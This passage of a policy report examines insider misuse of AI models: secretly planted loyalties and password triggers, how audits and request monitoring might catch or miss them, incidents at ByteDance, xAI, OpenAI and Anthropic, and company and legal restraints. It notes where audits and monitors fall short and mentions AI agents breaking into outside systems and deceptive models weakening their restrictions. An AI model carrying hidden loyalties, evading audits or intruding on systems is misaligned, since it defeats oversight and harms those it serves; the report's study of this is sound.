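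His weakest argument, as he says himself, is that the method for planting a loyalty may also provide a way to detect it. A company's researchers could plant loyalties in test models, study the traces this leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. The attacker also needs some way to confirm that the planting worked, and the company might discover the same check. Still, that check could depend on something only the attacker knows, such as a password.

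Banerjee also thinks a company could monitor what people ask AI to do instead of trying to understand everything the AI does. An insider who has an AI research agent plant the loyalty has to explain what she wants in fairly plain language, and her request will be much easier to understand than the work of a superhuman agent. This is probably the most practical of the five reasons, because logs of these requests would also help against private hacking projects and fraud.

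Monitoring employees' requests to the company's models would not help if an insider did the work by hand or used an outside model, and an executive might be able to exempt himself from logging. Someone also has to read the suspicious requests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Even an explicit request for a secretly loyal model may be innocent, since safety researchers build such models to test audits.

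Another of his reasons is that rival companies' models can be used to check each other. Someone who has planted a loyalty in Claude has probably not planted the same one in Gemini and GPT, so a government could give all three the same task and investigate any disagreement. Misalignment, by contrast, could affect every company's models at once, because the companies may all fail to solve the same technical problem.

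Comparing answers from different companies' models works well for tasks such as checking software for a planted flaw, but less well for political advice, where models differ for many innocent reasons. Comparison could also miss a model that acted on its loyalty once in ten thousand conversations, because it would agree with the others almost all the time. Banerjee accepts that comparison would fail if one attacker got into every company, or if one company got so far ahead that no rival model could check its model's work. He thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead. Outsiders also can't make the comparison while only the developer has the model.

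Banerjee adds that detecting a secret loyalty can let a company remove its source. A company that traces the loyalty to an engineer can dismiss her, report her to the police and retrain the model with more confidence. If it finds a misaligned model, by contrast, the next training run may produce another for the same reasons. The risk of getting caught and punished may also deter people from trying.

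A model's loyalty to someone doesn't prove that he planted it, because the loyalty might have arisen by accident. A model can name the company that made it, and its training data is full of people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. Something like this may explain why Grok looked up Elon Musk's views. If such accidents prove common, a guilty executive could claim that his model's loyalty was also an accident.

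Banerjee admits that foreign intelligence services would be hard to keep out even after a company had exposed one of their attempts. A chief executive may be just as hard to remove, and may also be the person who receives the audit report. The tampering could also be discovered too late to undo the damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose developer discovers the tampering nine months after release, when customers can no longer tell safe software from sabotaged software.

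### Checking a list of names

Banerjee's remaining reason is that auditors can list the people a model might be secretly loyal to, whereas a misaligned model could have almost any goal. He estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior government officials and leaders of AI companies. He adds another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if auditors include all technical staff with access to training systems at the leading companies.

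Auditors could then test the model for loyalty to each named person. They could check whether it grants a request from one candidate that it refuses from others. They could also pose as the candidate, since a model that takes orders from its principal must have some way to recognise him. A capable attacker would prepare the model for the obvious versions of these tests, so auditors would need realistic ones. Kwon agrees that the list is finite but warns that each check requires many conversations on different subjects to distinguish real favouritism from chance. A list of names is also little help against a model that obeys anyone who gives it a password.

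Testing more candidates also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly indicates a loyalty for 1% of the people to whom the model is not loyal, testing *n* such people produces 0.01*n* false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates tested | Expected false alarms per model | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 high-priority principals | 0.25 | 22% |
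| Those 25 and 500 insiders | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| Those 25 and 2,000 insiders | 20.25 | Almost 100% |

Even with the short list, most alarms would probably be false. Only about one innocent model in five would produce an alarm, but real loyalties are probably rare. Suppose one model in a hundred is loyal to someone on the short list, and the test catches half of these loyalties. If auditors tested a thousand models, they would get 5 correct alarms and about 250 false ones, so 98% of the alarms would be wrong.

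With the longest list, a company would have about twenty innocent people to investigate for each model it audited, most of them its own staff or a competitor's. It would probably soon start ignoring the alarms. Testing everyone flagged a second time would reduce the twenty false alarms to about 0.2, if the second test also had a 1% error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's.

Many errors would not be random in this way. A model may treat a company's founder differently because he appears so often in its training data, and it would do so again in the second test. Auditors could allow for this by comparing him with equally famous people. Any special treatment of a little-known engineer would be much more suspicious, because the model is unlikely to have learned her name from ordinary training data.

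## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

The main public cases from 2024 to 2026 are far more modest than Forethought's scenarios. No insider in these cases stole a frontier model's weights, planted a secret loyalty or used an unreleased model to attack another organisation. An engineer with normal access could copy a model's weights, use the model for private ends or alter it, and most of these cases involve the last two.

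| Case | Person and access | Kind of act | How it came to light | What followed | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern working on model training | Altering (sabotage) | Rumours on social media | Dismissal, lawsuit | His guilt, size of the loss |
| xAI, February 2025 | Employee able to edit Grok's system prompt | Altering | Users read the prompt | xAI removed the instruction | Whether anyone asked for it |
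| xAI, May 2025 | Someone who got past review | Altering | Strange replies on X | Promises of stricter review | The person's identity and motive |
| xAI, July 2025 | Nobody, according to xAI | Perhaps none | Users watched Grok 4's searches | New instructions | How training produced the habit |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outsiders, reportedly through a contractor's access | Directing to a private end | Press reports | Investigation | The contractor's role, what the group did |
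| OpenAI, October 2026 | Engineer with a staff AI tool | Directing to a private end, in support of bugging | Staff found a recorder | Dismissal, criminal charge | Everything he is accused of |

### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed the intern in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media. According to the rumours, he had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that he had maliciously interfered with model training in one research project, but that the figures were greatly exaggerated and its commercial models and products were not affected. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. He reportedly denied the sabotage and blamed other interns.

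A few weeks later, a paper he wrote with ByteDance colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He was evidently good at the work he had been given access to do, so a stricter test of ability would not have kept him out. If ByteDance's account is right, a temporary and very junior staff member could damage other people's training runs.

Sabotage of this kind is easier to notice than most of what an ambitious insider might try. Training runs that keep failing waste money and delay colleagues, who then have good reason to look for the cause. Someone who secretly trains a model to have a particular loyalty wants the run to succeed, and the resulting model seems to work. The case is therefore weak evidence about how soon a company would catch a subtler change.

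### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions in public on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction.

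Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

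The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, and the May one concerned a subject he had often posted about. xAI's explanation is plausible, since an over-eager employee might have made either change without being told to. But a company would probably give the same explanation if its leaders had ordered the change. xAI did not name the person behind the May change or publish the record of who made it, so outsiders cannot verify its account.

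Both changes were crude. Users can often get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and the May replies were so out of place that people noticed within hours. An engineer who put the same slant into post-training data would leave no instruction for users to find. In May, one person apparently got around xAI's existing review process. A company that relies on a second person's approval to protect its training data has to make sure nobody can skip that step.

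### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about contested political subjects. Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search X for what Musk had written about it. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its own opinion led it to look for Musk's. When asked which side "one" should support, the model did not always search for Musk's views.

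xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

If that is right, no insider misused anything. Some choice in training could still have encouraged the habit, perhaps unintentionally. But Grok showed users its searches, which anyone planting a secret loyalty would have tried to prevent. The behavior also depended on how the question was worded, which fits Willison's explanation better than a deliberate slant, since a deliberate slant would have been more useful if it worked with any wording.

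Musk has also changed Grok's politics openly. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Grok had told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next version gave low birth rates instead. Because he did this publicly, it looks more like a newspaper owner setting an editorial line than like insider misuse. It is also the clearest case so far of an AI company's leader steering a model's political answers, and he did not need to bypass a reviewer to do it.

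### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked for the company as an engineer since July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that he had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings, but that security cameras showed him near it on several dates. OpenAI dismissed him, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

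The charge is unrelated to AI, but the allegations include two uses of AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the complaint and on BBC reporting, says that between 17 August and 16 September he allegedly asked a "productivity tool" about OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, and where its leaders and outside partners met. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, a court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for employees, possibly the same one, to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

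The other allegation concerns a chatbot account in his wife's name, which investigators connect to his own. In late September, someone used it to ask about building, hiding and remotely operating a recorder. Some of the questions included identifying details of the device OpenAI later found. If this was an ordinary consumer account, this was customer misuse that any member of the public could have committed.

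If the allegation is true, only his use of the staff tool counts as insider misuse. The tool was useful to him because it could read documents and calendars, and the model did not have to be especially capable. The comparison with public models that Delaney and colleagues propose would completely miss this kind of advantage, because a public chatbot of equal ability has no access to a company's calendar.

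The alleged questions began about six weeks before anyone found the recorder. Many employees have good reason to ask where partners usually meet, so it would be hard for a monitoring system to identify an employee who asks without one. The records were much more useful once investigators had a suspect and could read his questions in order.

OpenAI said in October it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Both statements may be true, since a company has many other kinds of confidential files.

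Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI believes the recorder behind the television was installed around 28 September. If both dates are right, most of those recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

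The evidence on motive is disputed. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that the former worker was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who kept trying to recruit him for an AI venture. They also say that after his arrest, Saudi officials bought new tickets so his wife and son could leave the country sooner. His lawyers reply that the family had booked its trip more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He also had an interview for American citizenship the following month.

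In October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk and questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay any bail the court set. On 24 November the same judge released him on a $1 million bond. According to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Alfozan is to pay half, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He was referring to the government's evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia, and his remark did not settle who planted the recorder. Prosecutors say their investigation is not finished. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

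### Earlier warnings about OpenAI's security

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to the company's leaders and board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

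They complained mainly that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects they weren't working on. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's density and complexity may once have discouraged people from searching it for secrets, but AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. An employee with a private project could therefore have the company's own agents find what she needed, even in parts of the code she did not understand.

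OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain the model weights. One of the sources agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

The complaints are anonymous, and some may come from people who left on bad terms. But management seems to have shared part of the concern. According to one source, the executive in charge of a new internal security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

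Dividing the code into small projects with restricted access would make snooping harder, but researchers who can read each other's code also find mistakes in it and might notice tampering.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly with the help of a contractor's access. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the group used the model continuously after getting in, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. Its statement did not confirm the contractor's role or what the group did with the model.

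This was insider misuse if the contractor had authorised access and knowingly let friends use the model. If the group exploited that access without the contractor's knowledge, they were intruders, much like an outsider with stolen staff credentials.

When an AI company gives a model to partners, more people can misuse it, because each partner has employees and contractors whom the company did not hire and may not know about.

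AI companies have also exposed unreleased work to outsiders by accident. Mythos first became known because Anthropic had left details about it in a publicly accessible database, and the company later exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. At OpenAI, an internal menu went live in Codex, and some paying customers briefly saw GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models. These incidents weren't misuse, but such accidents can give outsiders some of the head start that employees have.

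### Leak hunts, private bets and disputed dismissals

OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to identify leakers among its staff. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give it to the model and compare it with internal documents, Slack messages and emails. asiae.co.kr's *OpenAI Faces Internal Conflict Over Adult Content Feature* attributes this to a report by The Information, a technology news site.

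Here the company has approved the use, and finding leakers is a normal part of protecting secrets. But a log of the model's work might look almost the same if an executive were using the model to find out who had complained to the board or a regulator.

Other cases involve confidential information but no reported misuse of a model, so, like ordinary trade-secret theft, they fall outside insider misuse as this report uses the term. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An insider who knows a product's launch date, for example, could bet on it without a model's help. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, an executive told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI has not revealed who the employee was or what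 the bets were.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI put corporate interests before safety, which the company denies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

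Nobody accuses the three researchers of misusing a model, and outsiders cannot yet tell whose account is right. The dispute is still relevant to insider misuse because a colleague who discovered misuse would probably have to describe confidential work to report it. The researchers fear that their dismissals have made staff less willing to speak freely. If they are right, rules meant to stop leaks could also protect a dishonest executive.

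### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Grok's failures came to light because it replies to users in public, and some of them enjoy testing it. An unreleased model has no public users to notice strange replies. If an engineer at the same company had used one to search a rival's software for flaws, the rival might never have learned how the attacker found them.

The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of which kind of misuse is most common. If a fraction *p* of cases becomes public, then *n* public cases suggest roughly *n* ÷ *p* in total. Suppose that 90% of unauthorised changes to a public chatbot's instructions become public, but only 1% of private projects do. Two known cases of the first kind would suggest about two in total, while one known case of the second would suggest about a hundred. These percentages are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones.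 Even with good estimates, the result would be very rough because there are so few known cases.

Companies also have some control over what the public learns. ByteDance commented about two months after the dismissal, once rumours had spread. xAI explained its changes to Grok after users had complained about them, and OpenAI's message about the bets was meant for its own staff. A company that catches an employee running a private project can dismiss her quietly to avoid alarming its customers. It may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as the employee's privacy or an unfinished police investigation, but outsiders then cannot learn from the case.

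No secretly loyal model is known, but that is only slightly reassuring. Suppose one model in a hundred is secretly loyal, and an audit catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes would still have about a 0.5% chance of being secretly loyal, down from 1% before the audit. An audit would be less likely to catch a well-hidden loyalty, and most internal models have had no outside audit.

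Executives are probably the most under-represented group, because a change a chief executive orders may look the same in the records as any other approved change. Outsiders would probably hear of it only if the model behaved strangely in public or if someone who had carried out the order told them.

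## What do AI companies do to restrain their own staff and leaders?

AI companies have several ways to stop an engineer from misusing a model, but nearly all depend on the engineer's managers wanting to stop it. A chief executive can exempt himself from a rule or have it rewritten. Anthropic offers the fullest public evidence on both problems because it regularly reports on its own lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) pointed out in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

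### A rule that would cover the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) lists several thresholds of AI ability, each with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. One threshold covers models that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that companies with such a model keep it from significantly helping even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" to cause a catastrophe.

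Anthropic expects that preventing insider misuse will require a usage policy for the company's own people, with controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. The recommendation covers both kinds of insider misuse that RAND left out of its 2024 report on theft: misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products, and unauthorised changes to models.

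But this is advice to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations if other companies do not, because a company that paused for safety might fall behind less careful ones. Its own plan for the same threshold includes watching for worrying behaviour by insiders but does not mention the chief executive. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says its models could plausibly reach this level of ability as soon as early 2027.

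Tying the strictest controls to automated research makes sense if the worry is a coup. That threshold is much less relevant to an engineer who uses a helpful-only model to break into a rival's network, because she could attempt this with a model that is nowhere near able to automate research.

Anthropic has also narrowed its promises about insiders before. On 14 May 2025, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the security standard it was about to apply to its strongest models. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The standard still covered basic insider risk, but the company defined this as risk from people with no access to the systems that process model weights, so the standard did not cover the engineers best placed to take a model.

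Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has separate sections on sabotage by AI, automated research and each of two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but none on misuse by staff. Its closest remark is that automated research under human control could upset the balance of power within a country as well as between countries.

### Fewer people with access, and a second signature

Limits on access to weights, training systems and helpful-only models reduce the number of people who could misuse them. Requiring a second person's approval means a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to do both, by replacing permanent access to weights with temporary access and requiring review of changes to the code that runs its products.

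Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It was also building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards than usual. Those controls might also stop someone who did it on purpose, but Anthropic doesn't claim this.

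Anyone who can grant exceptions to these restraints can undo them. For most staff, a security team or a manager grants exceptions. A chief executive can overrule both, but would usually have to ask somebody to make the change, and that person would then know about it.

Companies can also lose track of who has access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that for eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to and rate its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

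When Anthropic searched the exchanges afterwards, its model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the contractors but less so about the company's knowledge of its own systems, and Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely.

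The August report also confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview. This is probably the incident the press reported in April. If so, contractors played a more active part than Anthropic confirmed in its first statement.

Tightening access takes up a company's time. From early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. In its 2026 report on protecting research secrets, RAND expects a programme against insider threats to be workable in an ordinary company. The report's two highest levels of protection might require government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and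 communication. Few researchers would accept such rules if they could work for a rival without them.

### Logging what staff do

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, proposed in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that companies should, at a minimum, log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. He expects that as models improve, companies will also need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

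Adler is mainly worried about the models themselves. Companies use them to write security code and interpret safety tests, so a deceptive model could help weaken its own restrictions. He compares an AI company to a laboratory studying new pathogens, whose mistakes can harm people outside the building, and argues for monitoring even where a company fully trusts its employees. That reasoning may make monitoring easier for staff to accept. The monitoring logs would also record what employees asked the models to do, but someone would still have to check them for human misuse. People searching the logs for a scheming model may pay little attention to the person giving it orders.

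Anthropic has done part of what he proposed. In August it said it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its agents. It made the change after its models broke into real computer systems during safety tests, and its explanation is about how models behave.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". The company calls this moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. The records would cover model training as well as use, so they might expose an engineer who secretly added examples to the training data.

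Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a process for comparing a sample of post-training data with the published account of how Claude should behave. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and neither did a later repeat, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Stopping was reasonable given the staff time involved, but a clean result is weak evidence against careful tampering, because the check looked for glaring inconsistencies that Claude itself could recognise, and a dishonest engineer would avoid those. A check that staff expect can also deter tampering even if it never catches anyone.

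METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The trial assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, not the risk of staff misusing the models.

Comprehensive logs also reduce employees' privacy. Employees may ask a work chatbot about an illness, a dispute with a manager or how to report misconduct. If the chief executive can search logs meant to catch insider misuse, he could use them to find his critics. He could also have his own records left out. Giving control of the logs to someone he cannot dismiss would reduce both risks, but it wouldn't help employees who don't want anyone to read their conversations.

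### Models that refuse

Anthropic publishes a model spec, a document describing how its model should behave, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is used directly in training and is the final authority on the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. It instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, describes this treatment of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the document. The constitution also lists a seizure of power by people using AI among the worst possible outcomes, and it includes Anthropic and its employees among those who might attempt one.

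However, insiders may be able to get around a model's refusal. An engineer may be able to switch to a helpful-only version, and an executive can order the model retrained. Claude's constitution gives even higher priority to not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut Claude down or replace it. This is sensible because a model that fought its developers would be very dangerous if its own goals were wrong. But it means Claude can refuse to help a dishonest executive and still not be free to stop him from training a more obedient successor.

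Much therefore depends on the word "legitimate". An executive who acts behind his board's back has no legitimate authority to do so, but the model may know about the situation only from his instructions.

An insider might change Claude's constitution. thezvi observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it does not name who is in charge of amending it or who must approve amendments. Anthropic promises to publish the latest version within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it, inside or outside the company, so a model could be in use for up to 90 days under rules the public has not seen. Anthropic may also train models on unpublished guidelines, provided they are consistent with the constitution.

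An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues against thinking of Claude as a good person because doing so hides the power of the company that builds, configures and sells the model. The company does have the final say, but a model's refusal can still be useful if overriding it takes time and requires help from people who might object.

Anthropic has a prototype system that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It could expose an engineer who secretly replaced the approved model with her own, but it would not expose an executive who had the new weights approved.

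### The board, the trust and the staff

Anthropic also has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under the July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any deployment that depends on it. They then inform the board and the trust. Both must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky.

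Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to require an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. The trust had not asked for a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that in the trust's place he would ask for one no later than the next report. Unless the trust requires a review, Anthropic must get one only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information.

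Staff get more information than the public. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few omissions. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, which seems odd because it elsewhere names him as a possible danger.

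### What became of the 2025 recommendations

Forethought published advice to AI companies in April 2025, as did Stix and colleagues. Anthropic has since adopted a fair amount of this advice in some form, though not necessarily because of either group.

| Recommendation | Source | Anthropic by late 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that stop models from helping with coups | Forethought | Constitution requires refusal, even of Anthropic | Largely |
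| Audits of models, training data and code for secret loyalties | Forethought | Tests models for hidden goals; stopped one routine data check | In part |
| Security that holds against senior executives | Forethought | Recommends it to the industry for a future threshold | Not as a commitment |
| Openness about abilities, model specs and use of computing | Forethought | Publishes Risk Reports and the constitution | In part |
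| Sharing the best models with several independent groups | Forethought | Plans to keep its strongest known model, "Model 2", in-house | In part: METR had access to internal models early in the year |
| Safety tests before internal use | Stix and colleagues | The officer may allow temporary use before an audit is finished | In part |
| Rules on who may use internal models, and for what | Stix and colleagues | Fewer standing accounts; a full usage policy is only a recommendation | In part |
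| Two bodies dedicated to overseeing internal use | Stix and colleagues | Relies on the officer, board and trust | Not in that form |
| Safety documents for government and cleared staff before internal use | Stix and colleagues | Reports on some internal models after deployment | In part |
| Emergency plans made with governments | Stix and colleagues | Absent from the policy's governance commitments | No sign of it |

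Most of the measures Anthropic has adopted also protect against outsiders or misaligned models. Security that holds against a company's own executives is less useful for those purposes, and Anthropic has only recommended it to the industry.

### When the executive is the danger

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power, but argues that he could not remove government oversight by himself, and that it is harder to justify removing a protection that works well and imposes little burden. It adds that a leader might never consider seizing power unless he saw a clear opportunity. This last point seems right for someone who drifts into misuse, but the protections would do less to restrain a leader who was already looking for a way around the rules.

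Publishing the rules forces such a leader to choose between changing them openly and breaking them. The board must approve any change to Anthropic's policy, after consultation with the trust, and the company must publish the change by the day it takes effect. Even so, the policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, starting with a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The new version made most such protections recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, and there is no suggestion that anyone was seeking power, but the public could not prevent the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that the arrangement depends on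 trust because the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

Outside auditors are harder for an executive to intimidate than employees are. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and lets those it accepts publish criticism as long as they keep its secrets. It has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get. All of this depends on the company giving the auditors access. A separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, so an executive who changed those procedures through the proper process would pass.

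Staff who object are probably the strongest check at present, because a company still needs them and they can see things an auditor might not think to ask for. Suppose each of the 200 people who read an unredacted report had a 1% chance of speaking out about something alarming in it. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would speak out is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only five trusted colleagues knew, it would be about 5%. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why an executive hiding misuse would want to keep the project small. Dividing a company into closed projects protects its secrets but also makes it easier to limit who knows about misuse.

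Employees may also take the leader's side. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made other employees less willing to speak up. If AI agents take over most of the research, threatening to resign will give employees much less leverage.

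By then, models would have to do more of this work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, Claude objected that the company had completely redacted an incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the objection and called Claude's criticisms fair. A model that can read everything might notice what 200 busy employees miss, but Anthropic decided what to ask and whether to publish the answer. An executive with something to hide would not ask the model about it or publish what it found.

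These checks would be much stronger if they did not all depend on the same person's permission. For example, an outside body could hold a copy of the usage logs, the trust could decide who may read them, and staff could contact both directly. An executive would then have to get past several groups that do not report to him. This would be slow and would expose company secrets to more people, which is a real drawback when so much of the threat still comes from thieves.

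Forethought's best argument for accepting the drawbacks of such restraints now is that leaders do not yet know who will be in a position to seize power, so each has a reason to want the others restrained. The argument is weaker for any leader who comes to believe that their own company is pulling ahead.

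## What does the law require for models used only inside a company?

A chief executive can't change a statute the way he can change his company's usage policy, but most AI rules apply only once a company sells or releases a model. Kwon and Casper, who compared four American and European frameworks in January 2026, trace this to product law, which assumes that the danger comes from use by customers. An engineer could use an unreleased model to attack a rival months before those rules applied to it. Criminal law already forbids the attack, so AI law could add most by giving someone outside the company a way to find out about it.

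### What counts as deploying a model

In 2025 Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU to see whether any could cover internal models. The answer often depended on the meaning of "deploy". Three bills in Congress and one in Vermont expressly included a company's use of an AI system for itself. Colorado's AI Act defines deploying a high-risk system as using it, which could include use by the company that made it. A Texas bill defined "deploy" as "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues read the "or" as suggesting that a company can deploy a system without selling it. They concluded that most of the texts could cover internal use, but did not argue that courts should read them that way.

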